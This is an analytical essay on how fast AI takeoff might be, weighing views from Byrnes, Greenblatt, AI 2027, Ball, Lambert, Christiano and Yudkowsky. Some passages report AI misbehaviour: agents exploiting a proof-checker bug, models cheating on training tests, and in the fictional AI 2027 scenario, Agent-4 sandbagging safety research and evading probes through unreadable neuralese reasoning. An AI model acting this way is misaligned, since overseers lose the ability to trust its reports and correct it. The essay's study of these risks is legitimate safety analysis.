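Only the fastest rate fits within Byrnes's two years. But all four rates come from language models, and he thinks the next paradigm would improve faster. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he says the long series of improvements to language models is somewhat misleading and, to the extent that it is real, comes largely from their reliance on data and computation. A brain-like system wouldn't need a huge collection of human text. Its training runs would be cheap, so researchers could test many more ideas in a week.

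Byrnes's reading of the history depends on what counts as an improvement. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, an earlier version of his post, argued that human feedback and reasoning training should count as efficiency gains, because they let a small model match a much larger one without them. If that is right, researchers kept finding big improvements for years after the transformer. Byrnes calls the comparison with language models weak evidence in either direction.

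Greenblatt has named a plausible obstacle without showing that it would be as large as a factor of 1,000. Byrnes has explained why it might be overcome quickly, but he has no example of a learning algorithm that went from its first useful version to its best form, across such a wide range of tasks, in 30 person-years.

### After the coding agents

When Byrnes spoke to Liron in early 2026, coding agents had just become much more capable. Liron, a software engineer, no longer read most of his own code. He told Byrnes that language models seemed to be steadily catching up with the human brain, and asked whether they had gone further than Byrnes expected.

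Byrnes said he had never held a strong view, but that he would probably have been surprised by what language models could do. He had often said they would "plateau", but now thought the word had always been wrong because it implied that they would stop improving altogether. He pointed out that chess programs still get better at chess. He claims that language models will never match people in certain respects, however good they become in others.

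Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a comparable position invented language, science and the modern economy. He doesn't think the models would, because they can't keep learning after training as people do.

Liron suggested that a second program could take notes on the models' work and retrain them every few days. Byrnes doubted that this could continue for long without the models getting worse. He also warned against judging language models by their coding, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized data and practice tasks and have worked especially hard on programming.

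He still expected the next paradigm to go from almost unknown to radical superintelligence in "a year or two years or less than a year". He repeated that this had little to do with recursive self-improvement, which would only speed up the transition.

In 2025 he put language models in the same category of research tools as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. That claim looks weaker now, because METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. We would expect a much smaller effect from an ordinary tool, but we can't tell from it whether the models in the sealed box would ever invent science.

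The jump to superintelligence would also be smaller if language models had improved more by the time the new paradigm overtook them. Suppose superintelligence scores 100 on some scale of capability. If the best language model scores 20 when it is overtaken, the jump is 80 points, but if it scores 60, the jump is only 40. The new paradigm could therefore improve as quickly as Byrnes expects and still cause a smaller break in the trend. But if language models remain very weak at something important, such as building new fields of knowledge, the jump in that ability would be almost as large as if they had not improved.

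### Which premises carry the conclusion?

The human cortex supports Byrnes's claim that a powerful algorithm is waiting for someone to discover it. It doesn't support his claim about speed, since an algorithm could be simple and still take decades to get right. He also needs language models to fall short, or the new paradigm would arrive in a world that they had already transformed. The speed of takeoff depends mainly on two other premises, that little research would remain and that training would be cheap:

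| | Training is cheap | Training is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Little research remains | Sudden takeoff, possibly from a small team | Fast takeoff at a company with a large cluster, unless it runs short of chips |
| Much research remains | Many groups make steady progress over years | A path like that of language models so far |

Byrnes expects the top-left outcome. His premise about how much research remains matters most to whether takeoff is sudden, and it has the least evidence. He supports it mainly with a comparison to AlphaZero and his own picture of how the brain works. One commenter complained that he combined fairly uncontroversial points, such as how far AI is from the limits of efficiency, with controversial ones that rest on his intuition. Byrnes says he doesn't expect to convince many skeptics.

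In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. This scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's forecast, because it excludes an 18-month takeoff at a large company.

His other estimates are more useful here. He gave a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance of one at any time before AI becomes vastly superhuman. About half of his probability for such a jump therefore falls after full automation. Two years is a low bar for a discontinuity, so he must think a ten-year jump is even less likely.

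Greenblatt thinks the enormous investment in AI is evidence for a slower takeoff, because people who expected gradual progress had more reason to predict that investment than people who expected a small team to surprise the world. He counts this as a factor of about two in the odds, which would lower a 30% probability for Byrnes's scenario to about 18%, and a 90% probability to about 82%.

Byrnes concludes from his timetable that safety work on the new paradigm has to come before the paradigm does anything impressive. Anyone who waited for a warning would have two years at most to invent and test ways of controlling it. He doubts that early versions could help much, because he thinks a system capable of useful safety research would find it easier to invent superintelligence. Researchers can already study the brain, so he is trying to work out how human kindness and other social instincts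 arise and whether future AI could have something similar. This work could be valuable even if the chance of a sudden takeoff is only 10%, but it might not transfer to a paradigm that didn't resemble the brain. Greenblatt thinks that even if AGI is very different from language models, it is at least as likely to be unlike the brain as to be like it.

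## Why might a breakthrough arrive during self-improvement, and what would it change?

Byrnes expects people to find the next paradigm with only modest help from AI. But if AI systems are already doing much of the research, the discovery may come sooner, because more research per year should produce more discoveries per year, including new architectures.

### More research, more discoveries

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that human researchers make a breakthrough as big as the transformer once every nine years on average, and that one is equally likely at any time. The chance of at least one in t years is then

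$$P = 1 - e^{-mt/9}$$

where m is how many times as productive the research has become. With people alone, m is 1 and the chance over three years is 28%. If nothing has turned up by then and automation makes research ten times as productive, the chance in the next year is 67%. If automation only doubles productivity, the chance is 20%, compared with 11% for people alone.

We can also look at all four years from the start:

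| | Tenfold automation in year four | Twofold automation in year four |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough in the first three years | 28% | 28% |
| Breakthrough in the fourth year | 48% | 14% |
| No breakthrough in four years | 24% | 57% |

With tenfold automation, the breakthrough is more likely to come in the single year of automated research than in the three years before it. The most likely outcome with twofold automation is no breakthrough in either period.

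The m in this formula has to describe the kind of research that finds new architectures. A company using agents like those Kirgis and colleagues tested, which were good at engineering but gave up on ideas too soon, might make small improvements ten times as fast but find breakthroughs only twice as fast. That would put the company in the right-hand column.

The number of researchers could rise very quickly if the researchers were AIs. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, though the AIs would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

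### The breakthroughs in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a breakthrough in the middle of self-improvement. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through 2027. In January, every human researcher there manages a team of AIs, and the company's model Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. But its research taste, which here includes having an inkling of a new paradigm, only matches that of a scientist at the company's 25th percentile.

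In March, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 at work, OpenBrain makes several advances, two of which *AI 2027* describes. The first lets a model reason without writing all its thoughts as text. Today's language models reason at length by writing text and reading it back. Information inside the network flows from the early layers to the late ones, and the only way to send a result back to the start is to write a token. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits of information. The network's internal state at that moment is a list of several thousand numbers, and feeding this list straight back into the early layers could carry over 1,000 times as much information. The scenario calls this method "neuralese" and also gives the new models a long-term memory made of similar lists of numbers.

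The second breakthrough, iterated distillation and amplification, is a training method. OpenBrain first amplifies a model by letting it think for longer, use tools or consult copies of itself, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo learned Go in a similar way. Early versions work on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, models have become good enough at judging quality that the method also works on vaguer tasks.

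Only the first of these is a change of architecture, and neither idea was new in 2025. Researchers at Meta had published a version of the first in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspected that the leading companies had not adopted it because it slows down training. With neuralese, each step needs the internal state from the previous step, so the model can't train on a whole passage in parallel as a transformer can.

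*AI 2027* forecasts that the trade-off would look better by April 2027, partly because pretraining on existing text would make up a smaller share of all training. This shift has already started. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. So the automated researchers in *AI 2027* have to make a known idea worth using, which is much closer to what AI can do now than inventing a new architecture from scratch.

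The scenario also gives a figure for how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms. The figure includes time spent waiting for experiments. The last column below applies the invented rate of one breakthrough every nine years and isn't from *AI 2027*.

| Date in the scenario | Speed-up | What AI does | Chance of a transformer-sized breakthrough per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5× | Helps with coding | 1.4% |
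| January 2027 | 3× | Works in teams under each researcher | 2.7% |
| March 2027 | 4× | Does all the coding | 3.6% |
| June 2027 | 10× | Does most of the research | 9% |
| August 2027 | 25× | Can do every research task | 21% |
| September 2027 | 50× | Outperforms every human researcher | 37% |

The March breakthroughs raise the speed-up only from 3 to 4. OpenBrain gets the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but it lacks the chips to test everything they write. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, puts the speed-up at this stage at 5. It also gives a median estimate of about four years for people to get from this superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best researchers without AI help, with a 15% chance that no further work would be needed. At the speeds in the table, OpenBrain does nearly four years' worth of research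 by mid-August.

Going by the last column, March is early for a discovery as big as the transformer, and late summer is more likely. The story does include a second, larger change of architecture around then. Agent-4, the September 2027 model, starts designing a successor, Agent-5, that is still a neural network but "arguably a completely new paradigm". So people still direct the research when the first change comes, while the second comes from self-improvement with almost no human involvement.

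Kokotajlo and colleagues say other developments might play the same part as the March 2027 breakthroughs, and that progress in their scenario for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Their early 2026 review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the measures they could quantify was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the events of March 2027 would happen about a year late.

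*AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the same group's earlier models did. Much of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the group's forecasts slightly.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the speed-up in AI progress is close to the schedule in *AI 2027*. METR's figures imply that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, then AI makes progress on algorithms about 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is twice as fast with the last version of Agent-1 and three times as fast in January 2027. The comparison is rough, and a company can reach the scenario's speed without making the same discoveries.

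### When the old paradigm runs out

Faster research also reaches the limits of the current paradigm sooner. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field where human researchers would hit hard limits in five to ten years. Research going 100 times as fast would hit them in 18 to 37 days. In the scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's progress every week by September and is about to reach the limits of Agent-4's design.

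At that point a company has little left to gain from refining the old design, so the best use of its huge workforce is to look for a new one. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AI below human level may help with that search.

Genewein and colleagues also compare AI with human evolution, and think design could matter far more for AI than it did for humans. Human genes change slowly, so people became more capable mainly by building up knowledge and dividing labor, whereas AI systems can rewrite their own designs quickly. Their view is plausible, but as Byrnes stresses, humans have come a long way with a fixed brain architecture.

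The same report describes a barrier that could keep AI from finding its own replacement. Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues consider a model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with no scientific idea later than the early seventeenth century. They think it very unlikely that this model would reason its way to quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus and any notion of electromagnetism. If they are right, current models may be unable to form the concepts that a new paradigm needs. They suggest that overcoming the barrier may itself take a paradigm shift, in which case people, rather than automated researchers, would have to supply the breakthrough.

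How serious this is depends on how original a breakthrough has to be. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas in a new way, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. Genewein and colleagues put AI's achievements so far, including its proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two groups. The transformer looks more like the first or second too, because it reused attention from existing translation networks, although a completely new paradigm sounds like the third. Automated researchers might manage another discovery like the transformer without creating a new space of ideas.

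AI agents searching for a better architecture would also need a reliable way to recognize a breakthrough. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. Thousands of agents searching for an architecture would probably produce many false breakthroughs in the same way.

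### Faster climbing on the same hill

The policy writer Dean Ball assumes that companies will automate much of their research, but he says we don't know whether this will change the nature of AI. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he compares AI progress to a sports car passing a bystander at 200 miles per hour. The next car might pass at 300, and the bystander would barely notice the difference, or it might fly.

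Ball imagines a company with 1,000 researchers, of whom 800 look for improvements within the current paradigm and 200 look for new paradigms. Before automation, the company's methods become four times as efficient each year. He then considers what happens when the 800 get a vast number of AI assistants. In the extreme case, ten times as many researchers would raise the yearly gain to 40-fold, but he thinks that unlikely, because people have probably been finding most of the useful improvements already. The yearly gain might only double to 8-fold, or rise by a fifth to 4.8-fold.

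These gains require smaller speed-ups in research than their size suggests, because gains in efficiency multiply. If research went ten times as fast, a 4-fold yearly gain would become a million-fold one. A 40-fold gain requires research to go only 2.7 times as fast, which is less than *AI 2027* assumes for January 2027. The 8-fold and 4.8-fold gains correspond to speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.13 times. If the search for breakthroughs sped up by the same amounts, the invented rate would give a 12% to 26% chance of a breakthrough within a year.

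Ball treats that search separately, though. He doubts that current models have many great insights of their own, but a person with an insight could have many junior AI researchers test it. He thinks it would be strange if this brought no meaningful gains. Their size would depend on how good the 200 researchers' ideas are, how many directions remain untried, and whether those directions need new data from the physical world. The company would also have to decide which projects get the chips, and Ball expects office politics to be harder to automate than coding.

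The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but that friction will keep it from taking off. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential in hindsight.

Lambert's first reason is that AI is best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's prediction error, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and keep many measures in balance. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. He also remembers the excitement about automated architecture searches when he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, but they never changed his job.

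The second reason is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, as Liang also argued. The agents think alike, and they also need somebody to give them work. A researcher can gain a lot from running three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

His third reason is money. The early improvements from AI are local and use less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that companies will let AI use billions of dollars' worth of chips unsupervised. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly overall. It would matter more for a new architecture, because someone has to approve the expensive tests of whether its advantage holds at full size.

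Lambert expects AI to start making decisions about architecture, along with settings and other details. He expects the industry to become "supercharged at hill climbing", meaning that it will make small improvements to the designs it already has. He worries that this won't produce the paradigm shifts he thinks are necessary for continual learning or for models of how the world works. A series of small improvements can't reach a better design if the changes needed to get there make results worse at first.

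Some of what has happened since fits his account. Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast as before, which is a bigger change than "lossy" suggests, but a one-time increase in the rate of progress wouldn't refute him. Recent mathematical results are harder to reconcile with his view that AI would struggle to make novel discoveries. Genewein and colleagues list, among other work, an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Still, people had already posed those problems, and a proof can be checked, whereas a new architecture may have no agreed test until somebody has built it.

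Ball's division into 800 and 200 is the most useful part of this debate for the question of timing. If automation mainly helps the 800, self-improvement could become very fast while the wait for a breakthrough hardly changes. For a breakthrough to arrive during self-improvement, as it does in *AI 2027*, the 200 must speed up as well.

### If language models find the next paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the claim that AI agents, not people, will discover the paradigm he expects, which would make the sudden takeoff he predicts one more step in AI doing AI research. He first replies that he disagrees that AI agents will make the discovery, because he expected language models to be only another helpful research tool.

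His second reply is that even if language models find the new paradigm almost by themselves, he isn't sure he cares. He wants to know what happens after the shift. He regards the world before it as a lesser problem, and one that most safety researchers are already working on.

This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic. An algorithm that can learn anything a person can is equally powerful whoever discovers it, but who discovers it affects how quickly the rest of the work gets done. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, which adds up to 15 million person-years of thinking a year. At that rate, the 30 person-years of research that Byrnes allows would take about a minute.

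After that minute, they would spend their time waiting for training runs. Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks per run would then matter much more than his estimate of how much research is needed. The same workforce could also study how to control the new system before anyone trained a large version, if people could trust the workforce's findings.

### Changing architecture in mid-loop

A new architecture would also interrupt the self-improvement loop that produced it. Developers can keep training an existing network with a better method or better data, and the improvement can start to help within days. But they usually can't transfer an old network's parameters to a completely different design, so they have to train the new network from scratch, which takes about three months for a leading model.

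That delay matters more the faster the loop is already running. Suppose a new architecture is ten times as efficient as the old one but takes three months to train, and the old model can absorb other improvements in the meantime. At today's pace of about 6-fold a year, those improvements make the old model 1.6 times as efficient, so the new model comes out well ahead even if it can use none of them. At ten times today's pace, they make the old model 88 times as efficient. If the new model could use none of them, the old one would be almost nine times as efficient as the new one, which would need at least a 9-fold gain from those improvements to catch up.

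A company might therefore delay a change during fast self-improvement that it would have made immediately when progress was slower. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does something like this in June 2027. It is short of chips, so it decides against new giant training runs and keeps training the model it has. Its later model, Agent-4, starts as a copy of Agent-3.

Developers could shorten the delay by using distillation to pass on much of what the old network had learned. Some changes might also be added to an existing network. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss adding neuralese during the later stages of training, which would avoid training a new network from scratch. A design as different as Agent-5 couldn't avoid that so easily.

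Some accumulated engineering would also be lost. Ball counts better tools and infrastructure among the sources of yearly efficiency gains, alongside better data and small changes to the architecture. Data should mostly survive a change of architecture, but code tuned for the transformer's operations and years of experience choosing its settings might not. The AI systems doing the research would also start with less knowledge of the new design, since they learned from a literature full of transformers. But they are best at rewriting code, and might rebuild the tools far faster than people built them. They would probably need longer to learn how the new design behaves at large scale, because that takes experiments.

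Kokotajlo and colleagues worry most that people would no longer be able to read a model's reasoning. When a model thinks in text, its developers can read what it wrote. OpenAI's researchers caught some of their models cheating on the tests used in training partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. A model that thinks in neuralese leaves no such text. Developers would have to ask the model for a translation, which it could get wrong or falsify, or try to interpret the numbers directly.

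OpenBrain tries to monitor Agent-4 with probes, which are small detectors trained to look for patterns in a network's internal activity. The probes raise alarms when Agent-4 seems to be thinking about deception, but they also raise false alarms, so nobody can be sure that it is. The company also uses Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4, but Agent-3 can no more understand Agent-4's neuralese than people can understand Agent-3's. Probes trained on one architecture would presumably need retraining for the next, when developers would have the least experience of what normal activity looks like.

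In the story, Agent-4 intends to build Agent-5 to serve its own aims instead of OpenBrain's. A completely new design gives it a good opportunity because people can't compare the design with anything they already understand. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 when researchers add random noise to copies of it and the copies, oddly, get better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do it badly.

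This scenario is fiction, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say their uncertainty grows quickly after 2026. Reasoning in text wouldn't guarantee honesty, since they think companies might train models to produce reasoning that looks harmless, or models might come to think in an efficient artificial language. But they also think the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which they expect would make it much easier for people to notice a model working against them. A company that then switched to neuralese for the extra speed would give up that advantage while its AI was taking over the research.

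## Which orders of events fit gradual takeoff, and which fit discontinuous takeoff?

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world enormously. This argument doesn't depend on who discovers a new architecture, or when. An architectural breakthrough would undermine it only by letting developers skip the slightly worse versions.

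### A worse version first

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at research should come before AI that is excellent at it, so AI would speed up research slightly at first, then significantly, then radically. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate, he asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. If people need a year to double AI's abilities, an AI that can do the same in a year has already caught up with them. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If some system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier system that needed a month would have done so first.

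He also makes an economic version of the argument. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend $5 billion on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

To make the claim testable, Christiano defined slow takeoff by world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

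AI could improve gradually and still fail this test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world where AI is too small a part of the economy to matter until just before it transforms everything. If AI can fully replace human labor, a reply to the post puts the dividing line at AI output that triples every year. The table below shows the calculation for an economy where human output grows 3% a year.

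| Yearly growth of AI output | Growth of world output in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Slow by Christiano's test? |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 119% | Yes |
| 5× | 49% | No |
| 10× | 26% | No |

AI output grows smoothly in every row, so Christiano's test only separates fast growth from slower growth and doesn't distinguish jumps from smooth progress. It can also miss a jump. If transformers doubled world output in four years, and a new architecture then brought decades of progress at once, takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test but discontinuous by its largest step.

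Yudkowsky added that economic output may barely reflect what AI can do. A company can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. If an AI hid its abilities from its developers, those abilities also wouldn't show up in the output figures until it stopped hiding them. The test helps us judge how much warning the world would get from the economy, but we can't use it alone to sort the four orders of events.

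### What would a profitable field leave undiscovered?

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced very little power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody released a cryptocurrency that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

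His main example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological equipment, but they can't do even a tenth of what it takes to reach the moon. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness and will therefore find any easy change that makes it much more useful. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary of the debate, compares evolution in this account to a company that designs brilliant products for years before it sets up a sales department.

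Christiano's reply weakens the analogy a lot. But selecting for usefulness only helps if developers can recognize a useful design, and they can miss one in small tests if its advantage grows with scale.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend in Go programs with very little new technology. Christiano thought the jump came from a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and that it was worth only a few years of progress anyway. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it became dangerous, so somebody would already have found the easy gains. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

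Where the money goes matters more here than total spending. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive system might come from a "weird outskirt" of the industry, where somebody could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. Christiano doubted that such a place could exist, because a technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with what everyone else is doing. I think Yudkowsky has the stronger argument when it comes to architectures, because companies that earn their money from transformers have good reasons to spend nearly all of it on transformers, as Alexander has argued elsewhere.

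Christiano and Yudkowsky later discussed a possible example from a well-funded field. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky said that this, if true, would refute Christiano's view, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into the problem. The result would at least show that a serious laboratory can miss a large gain. But learning Atari games with less practice is quite different from an ability that companies compete to sell.

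### How sudden is a threshold?

Yudkowsky objected to gradual self-improvement on the grounds that a tiny change has a huge effect when it takes a loop's multiplication factor past 1. A system slightly worse at improving itself than one just past that threshold might therefore achieve almost nothing. He had made the same point about thresholds in 2008, using Fermi's reactor as an illustration.

How quickly that difference appears depends on how long each round takes. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 rounds to double. Each round in Fermi's reactor took roughly a tenth of a second, so doubling didn't take long. If each round of AI improvement required a three-month training run, the pace of improvement would take 173 years to double at a factor of 1.001 and almost two years at a factor of 1.1. Changes to the software around a model take much less time, and with one round a day,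 even a factor of 1.001 would double the pace in under two years.

Crossing the threshold is therefore sudden only if the rounds are very short or the factor jumps. A new architecture could cause such a jump. If a discovery raised the factor from 0.7 to 1.5, a loop that had been fading would start doubling its pace about every five months, even with three-month rounds.

Alexander found the nuclear comparison confusing, because nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons escaping, and any AI that can keep improving itself is in some sense already past the threshold. A better counterpart is that good ideas get harder to find. He also suspected that an AI could do two-thirds of research work without being able to do all of it, since interns in many laboratories do a lot of the work but still need the professor for some problems.

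Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding a prediction they disagreed about. Christiano proposed measuring how fast the computation needed for a task was falling, or how fast the value of AI's output was rising for fixed resources. Yudkowsky wasn't sure either measure would track anything important. Both expected fairly ordinary growth for some time, and Yudkowsky's forecast differed mainly in how it ended. Three months later they agreed on a bet about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Alexander hadn't worked out how it related to takeoff.

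One of Christiano's forecasts has since done well. He expected poor coding assistants to improve gradually and greatly speed up programming long before AI could do everything. Yudkowsky thought AI doing all AI research sounded like something from after the end of the world. Anthropic's recent acceleration, in which people still make the most important contributions, fits Christiano's picture better. AI that is mediocre at research has clearly come first. This counts against Yudkowsky less than it otherwise would, because he had said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap in coding assistants would surprise him. It is also weak evidence about an architecture nobody has built yet.

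### Insight, feedback and everything else

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) collects eleven arguments for expecting a jump. They fall into five groups, according to what would cause it:

| Cause of the jump | Arguments |
|---|---|
| A missing insight or part | Intelligence is one simple algorithm; a small change separated humans from other apes; the first AGI starts at a high level |
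| Feedback | AI improves AI |
| Chips and copies | Bigger brains bring outsized gains; developers can copy a finished system; training and running a system take far less computation than finding it |
| Thresholds | AI replaces people only once its weakest skill is good enough; small technical gains can bring large payoffs; AI gains value suddenly when it becomes slightly better than people |
| Precedent | AlphaZero was a jump |

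The strongest argument that an insight could cause a discontinuity is that a simple and valuable technology might take only one or two steps to discover, so each step would be huge. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if it had good reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than its survey suggests. Byrnes tries to meet the first condition with his argument about the cortex. AI Impacts also notes that we may already have the algorithm and lack only the chips to run it, in which case progress would more likely be continuous.

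AI Impacts says an intelligence explosion driven by feedback would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look like one to people living through it. Feedback loops are also common, and they rarely grow fast enough to dominate anything. AI Impacts said in 2018 that quantitative models predicting very fast growth would strengthen the argument from feedback. Economists have since built such models, and some plausible settings produce very fast growth, while others produce growth that dies out. These results strengthen the case for a fast takeoff, but not for a discontinuous one.

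Plentiful chips and fast copying can make a jump in AI capability larger without causing it. When somebody writes a better audio player, millions of people can copy it within a day, but they were already using players that were only slightly worse. Copying AGI would be different only if nothing nearly as good were already running on the available chips, and an insight or something else would have to cause that gap.

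AI Impacts answers the argument from payoffs with a hypothetical gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 meters per second. Manufacturers stuck at 100 meters per second would keep spending until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Buyers would see a large jump in speed but not in value for money. This answer depends on manufacturers knowing that the threshold exists, and AI developers can't spend money developing an architecture that nobody has thought of.

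None of the eleven arguments persuaded AI Impacts to expect a large jump, though it regards the matter as open. The arguments from insight matter most for the four orders of events because, if they are right, the size and timing of a discovery are decisive. Feedback matters mostly because it affects the pace of progress before and after the discovery.

### The four orders compared

Each order is compatible with both kinds of takeoff, under different conditions:

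| Order | Takeoff is gradual if... | Takeoff is discontinuous if... |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough first | early versions are useful but inefficient, and developers adopt them as soon as they match the old design | the new design does little until its last part is in place, and then runs on a large stock of existing chips |
| Both together | the new ability starts out weak and takes over research a little at a time | the new architecture supplies the one ability that kept AI from working alone |
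| Self-improvement first, breakthrough later | progress is already very fast, or the new design arrives in pieces | the old design has stalled, or one company develops a much better one in secret |
| Self-improvement with no breakthrough | AI takes over research task by task, with frequent releases | people keep capable AI out of research and then let it in, or a small gain crosses a threshold |

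If the breakthrough comes first, whether takeoff is gradual or discontinuous depends largely on when developers switch designs. Suppose the old design scores 100 on some test and has almost stopped improving, while a new one scores 30 and triples its score every year. The new one catches up after 13 months. If developers switch then, users see no jump, only much faster progress from then on. If developers wait another year, users see the score jump from 100 to 300. Christiano expects developers to switch early, perhaps while the new design is still slightly worse.

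An early switch to the new design might be impossible if the design doesn't work at all without its last part. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its developers about a standard training trick. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the best systems in the field, whose developers already know the tricks. His reply is convincing for a mature design but less so for a new one, because its standard tricks may not exist yet. Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree on this point, because Greenblatt expects useful partial versions and Byrnes expects hardly anyone to notice them.

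If a new architecture and recursive self-improvement arrive together, the jump in research speed depends on how much of the work AI couldn't do without the new ability. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can already do 90 hours' worth in almost no time, leaving 10 hours. If a new architecture lets AI do the rest in six minutes, research becomes 100 times as fast overnight, unless it has to wait for chips. If AI instead takes over one hour's worth at a time, the first gain is only 11%, but later gains are larger. Replacing the last hour with six minutes of AI work makes research ten times as fast in one step.

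Those are jumps in the speed of research. Capability would still have to climb afterwards, and frequent releases could keep that climb gradual.

If self-improvement comes first, whether a new architecture counts as a discontinuity depends mostly on the pace of progress just before its discovery. A tenfold gain in efficiency is worth 1.3 years of progress at today's rate, and less if self-improvement has sped progress up. But if the transformer has reached its limits and efficiency is improving by only 20% a year, the same gain is worth 12.6 years, which passes the ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity. AI Impacts uses judgment to decide which past years to extrapolate from. Someone who extrapolated from the faster years before the slowdown would see the same discovery as a return to the earlier trend.

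Self-improvement without a breakthrough seems to fit gradual takeoff most naturally. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that in Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, for example, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very steep.

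Christiano described one way this order could produce a hard takeoff. People might refuse to use AI in AI research, or be unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then start using it. For example, if a ban were lifted when the banned models could quadruple the pace of research, most of that acceleration would come at once. A longer ban would lead to a larger change, provided the models kept improving.

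A threshold could have a similar effect. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. With one release a year, people would see it jump straight from 66 to 200. With four, they would also see systems at about 87, 114 and 150, which would be frightening but not a single leap.

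### A breakthrough inside a gradual takeoff

A major breakthrough in the middle of self-improvement can fit gradual takeoff as Christiano describes it, because his claim concerns what systems can do, not how they work. He told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view on whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology in a dangerous one. He claimed only that earlier systems could do practically the same things.

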